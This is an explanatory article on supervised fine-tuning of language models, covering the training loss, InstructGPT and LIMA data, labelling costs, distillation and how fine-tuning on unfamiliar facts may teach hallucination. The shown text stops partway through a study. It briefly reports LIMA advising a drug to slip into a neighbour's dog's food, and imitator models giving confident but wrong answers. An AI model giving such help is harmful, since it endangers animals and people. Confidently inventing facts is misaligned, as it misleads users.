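# Limits of supervised fine-tuning: labelled data, overfitting and human preferences

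## What supervised fine-tuning is and how it changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training in which a language model learns to reproduce example answers that people or other models have written. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that responds to requests. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, illustrate the difference with the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". Before SFT, a model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", as though the prompt were one line in a list of requests. After SFT, the same model starts to explain how to make tiramisu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar example from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 could continue "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such questions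 often appear in exam papers.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program builds an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of general text, such as web pages. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, notes that if a prompt looks like the start of a web page or a forum thread, a base model may simply continue the page. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists other typical failures: repeating the question, making up further questions, adding background, or answering in a form that people find unhelpful.

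A demonstration is a prompt paired with an example answer for the model to reproduce. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI models that became a template for later assistants, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set held about 13,000 prompts, with prompts like "Write a story about a wise frog". Some came from the contractors and some from customers trying out earlier versions. Such contractors are usually called labellers, a term that also covers people who judge answers instead of writing them.

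### The loss

SFT keeps the base model's training task, next-token prediction, and changes the text. A training program runs the prompt and the example answer through the model and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. At every position the model has the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example to go on, whatever it would have written itself. The loss, which is the number that training lowers, is the sum over the answer's tokens of minus the logarithm of that probability:

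loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. This quantity is called the negative log-likelihood. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its average over all demonstrations as the standard objective.

Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1.

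| Token | Probability p | −log p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| second | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| third | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The unrounded losses add up to 3.22, which is minus the logarithm of 0.04, the probability of the whole answer. The third token accounts for about 72% of the total, and it also dominates the update. A model computes a raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities, and training pushes up the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p. The answer token with the lowest probability therefore gets the largest correction, and a token with a probability near 1 gets almost none.

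Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss. The model still receives the prompt as input but isn't trained to write prompts. Raschka calculates that with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, about 95% of the terms in a loss over the whole text would come from the prompt. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, presents both versions as options, and *Finetuning to Follow Instructions*, a chapter of Raschka's textbook, describes the research on the choice as mixed.

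Training adjusts the model after each small batch of demonstrations, and one full pass through them all is an epoch. Developers hold some demonstrations back and compute the same loss on them. This validation loss shows whether the model is improving on answers it has not trained on. Raschka's *Supplementary code for the Build a Large Language Model From Scratch book* includes a log of a run on GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. The average loss per token started at 3.72 on the training examples and 3.64 on the validation examples. After two epochs, it had fallen to 0.42 and 0.93. The probability the model gave the typical validation token rose from under 3% to about 40%.

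In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 25*, Thomas (2025) repeated the textbook exercise but, because of a typo, trained for five epochs instead of two. After the second epoch, the validation loss rose fairly steadily while the training loss kept falling. This is overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on examples outside the training set.

A validation set normally contains requests of the same kind as the training data. An out-of-distribution request is of a kind missing from the training data, such as a request for a recipe when every demonstration was a poem. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a recipe is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning on poems, but the base model's original training text surely included plenty of recipes. This matters when interpreting almost any experiment on the subject.

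### What the training alters

SFT changes a model less than the tiramisu example suggests when the change is measured token by token. Lin and colleagues gave requests to tuned models and checked where the base model ranked each token of the answers among possible next tokens. They counted a position as shifted if the base model ranked the token below third. Only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in three pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, and in two of those pairs the tuned model had been tuned by SFT alone. Most shifted tokens concerned style or caution ("However", "Here", "cannot"), and they were disproportionately common early in the answer. For most of the factual content, the base model would have picked the same tokens. A base model given the opening "Thank you for asking! The" could continue with a fluent answer by itself.

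Experiments by Hewitt and colleagues suggest why so little has to change. They trained the base model Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 example answers with the prompts deleted, so that nothing in the training connected an answer to a question. An automatic judge then compared its answers with those of a model tuned in the ordinary way on the full demonstrations. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of these comparisons, where 50% would have meant equal quality, while the base model won only 2.4%. The base model could already match answers to questions, but it lacked a tendency to produce answers. In 80.4% of cases it gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other question, slightly more often than the model tuned on full demonstrations did (77.4%). Even three hand-written rules raised the base model's score to 24.4%. They favoured ending the text as it grew longer,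 penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

A change to a small share of tokens can still be significant. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet knowing which of the other 5% to change, and how, could still be very hard. The counting method also makes the base model look more like the tuned model than it is, because at every position the base model receives the text that the tuned model has written so far. So an opening word that changes the direction of the whole answer counts as one shifted token.

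Those measurements come from chat models of 2023. More recent ones cover mathematics and reasoning, and compare SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers and is trained to favour those that score higher. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that SFT shifted 5.5% of positions and kept the base model's top choice at 78.9%, which is close to the older results. RL changed the model less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found that, on competition mathematics problems, SFT changed the probabilities at more positions than RL did. SFT brought in tokens from further down the base model's ranking, while RL tended to reorder the leading candidates.

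### Copying an expert

SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which means learning a task by copying an expert. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, link it to Pomerleau's 1991 work on the method. In a language model, the expert is whoever wrote the demonstration, and each action is a token. The target answers are fixed before training begins, and the model's own answers are not used. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore class SFT as off-policy, meaning that the training answers come from people or other models. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model during training, and each complete answer is called a rollout. Because SFT never trains on rollouts, it does not directly correct the mistakes that appear in them, including early mistakes that lead to later ones.

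The loss does not depend on how the model distributes probability among the other tokens. The model gave the third token in the table a probability of 0.1, so the loss is 2.30 whether most of the remaining 0.9 was on a good synonym or on the first word of a falsehood. As CSET observes, standard SFT gives developers no way to train a model away from especially bad outputs.

Jiang and colleagues make the contrast with RL exact by rewriting the SFT update as an RL update. In their version, the model samples an answer and is rewarded only if it matches the demonstration word for word. The reward is 1/p, where p is the model's probability of writing that answer. For the three-token example, p is 0.04 and the reward is 25. Because a match occurs with probability p, the large reward and the rarity of matches cancel on average, and the demonstration has the same weight in the update however unlikely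 the model was to write it. If the reward for a match were always 1, that weight would shrink in proportion to p, and an answer the model almost never writes would barely change it.

This lets developers introduce behaviour that the model would not have found by itself, which Zhao and colleagues count as the main advantage of off-policy training. However, the model also learns from poor demonstrations in the same way.

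### Where SFT stands in the sequence of training

Ouyang and colleagues set out the sequence that many later projects adapted. They began with SFT on demonstrations. Labellers then ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, they used RL to adjust the SFT model towards answers with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains on comparisons without a reward model.

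In 2026 SFT is usually one stage among several. Developers use it to teach instruction following, adapt a model to a specialist field and instil safe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues say that on-policy training is often needed afterwards to correct what the model does when it generates its own text. For models that reason at length, the demonstrations include a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. Yu and colleagues call SFT on such demonstrations a crucial foundation for reasoning ability, and much current research is about how to make it a good starting point for RL. Stronger models now write many of the demonstrations, and Jiang and colleagues, who reviewed applications from 2023 to 2025, found a continuing move towards data from models whose weights are public.

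### Three different complaints

Criticism of SFT tends to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that SFT needs a lot of good data. CSET lists the expense and difficulty of collecting or writing demonstrations among SFT's main limits. Researchers can test the claim by varying the number, quality and source of the demonstrations and comparing the results. The data needed may well depend on the task, since teaching a model to respond at all is easier than teaching it to do something it cannot yet do.

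Another claim is that SFT overfits and transfers poorly. Yu and colleagues list severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the weaknesses of plain imitation. Zhao and colleagues attribute these problems more to narrow data and the mismatch between training text and real use, and do not think imitation is inherently unable to improve behaviour. Results from Hewitt and colleagues partly support both views. After training on just 571 poems, Llama-2-7B beat the ordinarily tuned model 22.9% of the time by giving general answers to general requests. After training on 1,000 chess games, it won 2.1% of the time, no better than the base model, and nearly everything it wrote was a chess game.

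The remaining criticism of SFT is that it does not convey fine preferences. A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but not how much better it is than the next best, so more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. The InstructGPT results fit this view. Labellers liked the RL models' answers best, followed by those of the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and GPT-3 without one. But the RL models also drew on more human work, in the form of comparisons on about 33,000 further training prompts, so the ranking alone does not show how much of their advantage came from comparing answers and how much from having more data.

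## Gathering demonstrations: how many, how good, at what cost

Whether SFT needs a lot of good data depends partly on how people make the demonstrations. InstructGPT's are a well-documented example.

### From prompt to finished example

OpenAI first needed prompts containing plain instructions, which customers seldom gave GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to write some. Labellers wrote some prompts for any task they could think of, some that combined an instruction with several worked examples, and some based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI used the resulting demonstrations to train a first model that could follow instructions. It put this model online with a notice that what people typed might be used for training, and customers' prompts became the second source. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each user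 and never split a user's prompts between the training and test data.

The training set contained 11,295 prompts from labellers and 1,430 from customers. The larger figure overstates the variety, because the researchers built several demonstrations from a single instruction by pairing it with different worked examples. Most answers were also short, and half of those written for the labellers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

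Candidates for the labelling team came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. The researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best, and looked for about 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, with 6 as a rough pass mark. The final choice was partly subjective, since they wanted a team that could recognise offensive language about many groups. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

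Labellers worked from written guidelines, asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room and skipped prompts whose purpose they could not understand. The guidelines asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, as when a user asked for something dangerous, labellers writing demonstrations for training had to put helpfulness first, but those judging the finished models had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

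For Llama 2, a family of open models released in 2023, Meta had reviewers read the demonstrations before training. They either approved a demonstration, corrected small faults in it, or sent it back with comments. The labellers had already passed four tests and had to answer at least six prompts in the last one. Even so, Meta found that demonstrations from different suppliers produced models of markedly different quality.

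Recruitment has since become more automated. Bianet's October 2026 report *Humans in the machine* describes video interviews in which an AI avatar questions candidates for expert work. Mercor, a large recruiter in this market, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Strict selection does not guarantee careful work. One contractor told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and her colleagues got no pay for tasks that ran over.

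### A million examples of the wrong kind

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a much cheaper source of data. FLAN and T0 are public collections of existing research datasets, such as questions with known answers or texts to classify, rewritten as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and compared the resulting models with their SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

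The SFT model, trained on the smaller set, did better on customers' prompts than the FLAN and T0 models. The researchers describe those two as slightly worse, but the gap looks larger in direct comparisons. Labellers preferred FLAN's answer to the SFT model's only 29.8% of the time, and T0's 26.8%.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, especially classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard to make such collections as varied as the requests of real users.

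The comparison favoured the SFT model, however. The test prompts came from new customers but through the same service, and the judges came from the team that had written the demonstrations. The experiment is good evidence for matching the data to the intended use, but weaker evidence that 13,000 careful examples beat a million in general. The researchers thought the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

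### LIMA's thousand examples

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) went much further in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations, without RL or comparisons. Of the demonstrations, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

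"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" aimed for varied prompts but answers in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange, the researchers took only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that weren't written in the first person and didn't refer to other answers. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it. They chose when to stop training by hand, using 50 further prompts, because the loss on held-out text was a poor guide to answer quality.

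LIMA's thousand examples were fewer than InstructGPT's demonstrations, but the answers were much longer, so LIMA probably had at least as much text to imitate. Multiplying the number of LIMA examples from each source by their average length gives about 685,000 tokens of answers. The same calculation for InstructGPT's demonstrations, including those held back for validation, gives about 620,000. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently.

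In the main test, crowd workers saw 300 prompts, each with one answer from LIMA and one from another system, and chose the better answer or called a tie. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The comparisons used the systems available in April 2023. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model trained on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset.

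The percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 gave the better answer 57% of the time. The Alpaca comparison is the closest to a controlled one because both models started from the same base model. However, a language model generated Alpaca's examples, so the data differed in source as well as amount. The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. They rated half as excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

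#### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues then varied one property of the data at a time, using a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test diversity, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared 2,000 training examples from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange gave clearly better results, although the two sites differ in other ways too. To test quality, the paper compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the score by about half a point. To test quantity, it increased the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold, and the scores stayed flat.

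The flat line shows only that more examples from the same site did not raise helpfulness scores. The extra examples added little variety because they all came from that site. Helpfulness also depends heavily on presentation, and much of the filtering concerned presentation too. A model that got better at mathematics might have gained nothing on this scale.

Adding a missing kind of example made a large difference. LIMA's original training data contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46.

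#### Safety

Only 13 of the 1,000 demonstrations showed the model refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer, and that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product.

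### Does fine-tuning only teach format?

Zhou and colleagues used LIMA to support a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. Later training teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, SFT selects a style that the base model can already write in, so a small set of examples should be enough. The findings of Lin and colleagues on how few tokens change, and of Hewitt and colleagues on training without prompts, also support this view.

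LIMA's evaluation relied mostly on which of two open-ended answers people preferred. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks whose answers can be marked right or wrong. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. They did the work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in more data being valuable.

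Performance kept rising with more data, and the researchers fitted a power law to it:

P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. These constants give the following curve.

| Maths examples | Accuracy on the fitted curve |
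|---|---|
| 100 | 35.5% |
| 1,000 | 48.0% |
| 2,000 | 52.5% |
| 7,500 | 62.4% |

Each doubling of the data multiplies the model's maths accuracy by about 1.09, but its coding accuracy by only 1.03. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it would put maths accuracy above 100% at about 280,000 examples. It was also fitted to a handful of data sizes per model, so another slowly rising curve might fit equally well.

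People often state such laws in terms of error, which makes it easier to see how much data high accuracy requires. Suppose, for illustration, that error falls in proportion to n^−0.2, where n is the number of examples. This exponent does not come from these experiments. Doubling the data then cuts error by about 13%, and halving the error takes 2^(1/0.2) = 2^5 = 32 times as much data. A team with 1,000 examples and an error rate of 20% would need 32,000 examples to reach 10% and just over a million to reach 5%.

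In the most useful experiment for settling the dispute, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from LIMA and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They measured the accuracy of both and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which copy's answers were better.

| | Maths problems | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 21% |
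| Correct after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA-trained model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-trained model | 0.24% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. A preference test can therefore make a small, well-styled dataset look sufficient when the model still lacks the skill. On the multi-step questions, however, the judge's preference matched accuracy.

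Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. This explains most of the disagreement between the two sets of results. LIMA's tests largely measured the form of an answer, which a model learns from very few examples, whereas skill at a demanding task keeps improving with many more.

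It is less clear whether the extra examples create a skill or make an existing one easier to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to make the question precise by asking how short a program can be if it has access to a base model and must reach a given score on a task. The length includes any compressed prompts, training examples or extra model weights in the program, but excludes the base model and standard software. On this definition, adaptation is superficial if a short program is enough.

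Their results suggest that a base model needs little added information to show much of its ability. The base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, reached 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that Raghavendra's results do not refute the hypothesis, because a claim about how little a model needs makes sense only for a stated level of performance. Their program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist.

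The answer also varies with the type of behaviour. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) changed only the last layer of a base model, which converts its internal state into token scores. This was enough for safety and for reducing toxic language, but it left a gap on maths and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a change can be simple without being confined to the last layer. Refusing may be an easy form of answer to learn, but LIMA's 13 examples of refusal did not teach the model to recognise disguised requests that it should refuse.

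### Choosing examples

For Llama 2, Meta started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too poor for training a conversational model. It set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones from its own suppliers, which notably improved the results. Meta decided that tens of thousands would be enough and stopped at 27,540. That is 27 times LIMA's total, and Meta later trained the model with human comparisons as well, so its experience supports careful selection more than it supports stopping at 1,000.

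The curves fitted by Raghavendra and colleagues show how much the choice of examples can matter. For instruction following, they used Dolly, which contains general requests such as "How do I start running?", and Conifer, whose prompts contain many explicit constraints, much like those in the test. For all three of the smaller models, the curves give higher scores for 1,000 Conifer examples than for 15,000 Dolly examples. With Llama-3-8B, the scores are about 55% for Conifer and 49% for Dolly.

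The researchers describe Conifer as the higher-quality set, but it probably does better here mainly because it resembles the test. A developer whose users ask how to start running might get more from Dolly. The FLAN and T0 results also show that a dataset that is good for one purpose can be poor for another.

### What an example costs

Published prices are hourly rates, and most cover a mix of writing answers, grading them and devising hard questions. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide based on job listings from early 2026, gives an average of $31 an hour, with about $20 near the bottom and over $100 at the top. Specialists earn much more. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Emirati newspaper's account of New York Times reporting, gives an average of about $105 for work through Mercor and about $50 for its more general tasks. Dagens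 PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from a Swedish business site, lists Mercor's advertised rates as $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Mercor's chief executive says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply.

Pay also varies within a field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, recorded that on 4 December 2026 Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, 12.5 times the $24 advertised by Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst.

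The price of an example depends on how long it takes to write as well as the hourly rate. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred workers wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and another worker then reviewed it. If we assume an expert example takes three hours, writing it at $105 an hour costs $315, or $315,000 for a thousand. If we assume a general example takes half an hour, writing it at $31 an hour costs $15.50, or $15,500 for a thousand. Neither figure includes review or the supplier's fee. With the illustrative exponent above, halving the error of a model trained on 1,000 expert examples would require 31,000 more, which would cost nearly $10 million to write.

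Some fields require more human-written demonstrations than others. A computer can run code and check the result, so a model can practise coding by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. Developers can also have a stronger model write the answers, which is cheaper but has its own problems.

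Figures for individual languages are scarcer and less reliable. About 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, so a developer working in another language has less material to build on. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that offered €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3. An advertised rate may therefore be a poor guide to what labellers earn, and perhaps to how carefully they can work.

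Demonstrations are a tiny part of the text a model learns from. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that paying people to write the entire training sets of 64 models would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Small sets of demonstrations are affordable largely because the base model has already learned from the rest of that text.

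### Whether to buy the next thousand

A developer can estimate how much more data would help by training separate copies of the model on a quarter, a half and all of the existing examples, then plotting their scores on prompts that resemble real use. If the score is still rising between a half and the whole, another doubling will probably help, though usually by less. Training settings need adjusting for each dataset size. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the number of examples per update mattered a lot with small datasets, so a badly chosen setting could distort the curve.

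Suppose a thousand maths examples cost $15,500, as in the calculation above. On the fitted curve for Llama-3-8B, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds about 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, at roughly $3,400 a point. Going from 6,500 to 7,500 adds only 1.2 points, at about $13,400 a point. The later gain would also be hard to detect, because an accuracy near 60% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

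A model's failed answers can show what needs fixing, so they are worth reading before paying for more examples of the same kind. If answers have the wrong form, a few dozen well-chosen examples may fix them, as LIMA's 30 dialogues did. If the model handles some kinds of request badly, new kinds of prompt are likely to help more than additional familiar ones. If the reasoning is wrong, the developer probably needs many more examples of that task, or a better base model. Curves fitted by Raghavendra and colleagues put Llama-3-70B at about 69% on maths after 1,000 examples, and the 8-billion-parameter version at only about 62% after 7,500. The larger model costs more to run, so the choice depends on how heavily people will use the model.

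Meta used a simpler check before it stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2. Its team compared the labellers' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples. The model's answers were often just as good, so the team moved more of its labelling effort from writing answers to comparing them.

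## Demonstrations that go beyond what the model knows

Even a carefully written example answer may contain a fact the model hasn't learned, such as a date, or require a skill it lacks, such as the arithmetic behind a total. SFT still trains the model to produce that date or total. The model may learn the missing fact or skill, but it may also learn to write plausible dates and totals in a confident tone, since that lowers the loss too.

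Developers run into this problem when they copy answers from a stronger model to save on labelling, and when human experts write down facts that the base model does not have.

### Copying a stronger model

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such imitation more strictly. Without paying for ChatGPT's services, they collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data.

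About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good or better. The imitators did much worse against ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
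| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

As the number of training conversations grew, the crowd workers' ratings soon levelled off, and scores on tests of general knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell. A larger base model improved both the ratings and the scores.

The imitators did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitator with the most training data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered again, it gave another list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When the researchers asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, an imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expert knowledge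 could easily miss such errors. The researchers also had GPT-4 act as a judge, and its judgments showed the same trends.

Format may explain some of the fall on Natural Questions. The test counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, and conversational training encourages full sentences. Format could also explain part of the gain from the 6,000 targeted examples, which had the test's terse style and are very unlikely to have contained most of its facts. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the general conversations did not improve results on any of the three benchmarks.

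### When imitation transfers skill

Gudibande and colleagues copied ChatGPT's finished answers without checking whether they were right. Later projects have also copied the reasoning, and many check whether it reaches the right answer. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with showing in 2025 that copying reasoning can greatly improve small models. DeepSeek selected reasoning generated by its R1 model and used it for ordinary SFT. A small model may be able to learn each step of a chain of thought even when it could not have produced the answer directly.

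In the usual check, described in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), the stronger model works through problems whose answers the developers already have, and the developers keep only the reasoning that reaches the right answer. This can let through bad reasoning that happens to get the answer right. Yu and colleagues cite research in which selecting for relevant and coherent steps improved the results further.

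*CoT-Proxy* (November 2026) shows how much a student can now gain from a closed model. OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Luna, so *CoT-Proxy* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Luna's visible outputs and the short summaries of reasoning that OpenAI supplies. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. The method adds a penalty based on KL divergence to plain SFT. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty kept the student close to its original way of writing.

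A student model also has to be able to learn from its teacher's demonstrations. Yu and colleagues review research that finds weak models struggle to learn from long chains of thought, and do better with some shorter reasoning mixed in or with a medium-sized model as an intermediary. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Students can learn more from reasoning that goes directly to a conclusion than from reasoning that explores many branches.

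Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain is new skill. In one experiment in the survey, ten examples with corrupted content were enough to improve reasoning substantially, which suggests that the student could already reason and needed only the format. But other studies found that SFT increased the range of problems a model could solve in repeated attempts, or that models combined simple skills from training to solve harder problems.

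Facts seem to transfer less easily than skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gave one teacher additional facts and another the additional skill of following a branching tree of steps instead of a single chain. The student wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. It learned the skill but not the facts. One likely reason is that this method weights each token by the student's own probability, so training has almost no effect on a name the student would almost never write. SFT has its largest effect on such names, which creates a different problem.

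### Why an unfamiliar fact might teach guessing

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that SFT can teach a model to hallucinate, or present made-up claims as fact. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his two examples. The model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of Star Wars, and "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Suppose the base model has learned the genre but was not trained on any text about the spin-off, and each answer is a single token with the following hypothetical probabilities.

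| Answer | Probability p | Loss | Push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sci-Fi | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Solo | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.998 |

The update for "Sci-Fi" strengthens an existing link. It also makes the model more likely to answer such questions from stored information, which will produce correct answers about other films whose genres it has learned.

The update for "Solo" is about two and a half times as strong, and the model has no stored knowledge of the answer. Training can lower the loss by adding this one fact or by making any plausible film title more likely after this kind of question. When a user then asks about another film the model has never encountered, the added fact doesn't help, and the habit leads the model to confidently invent a title. Both updates also make "I don't know" less likely, although for "Solo" that would have been the honest answer.

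Labellers cannot see what the model knows, so they cannot tell whether a demonstration goes beyond it. Goldberg (2023) sets out Schulman's argument at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and adds that copying a stronger model has the same flaw. When the teacher states facts that the student doesn't know, the student learns to make facts up. The student may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but its teacher could not. Leo Gao had made the basic point in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that the human demonstrator may know more than the model.

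One reader objected to the essay by pointing out that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the models trained with RL. That measurement covered tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, whereas Schulman was concerned with questions that a model has to answer from memory. Another reader doubted that the argument holds when training adjusts the whole model, since the update might add the missing fact, a possibility that needs to be tested by experiment.

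### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a Google base model called PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew before training, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

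- highly known (24%), where the most likely answer was always right;
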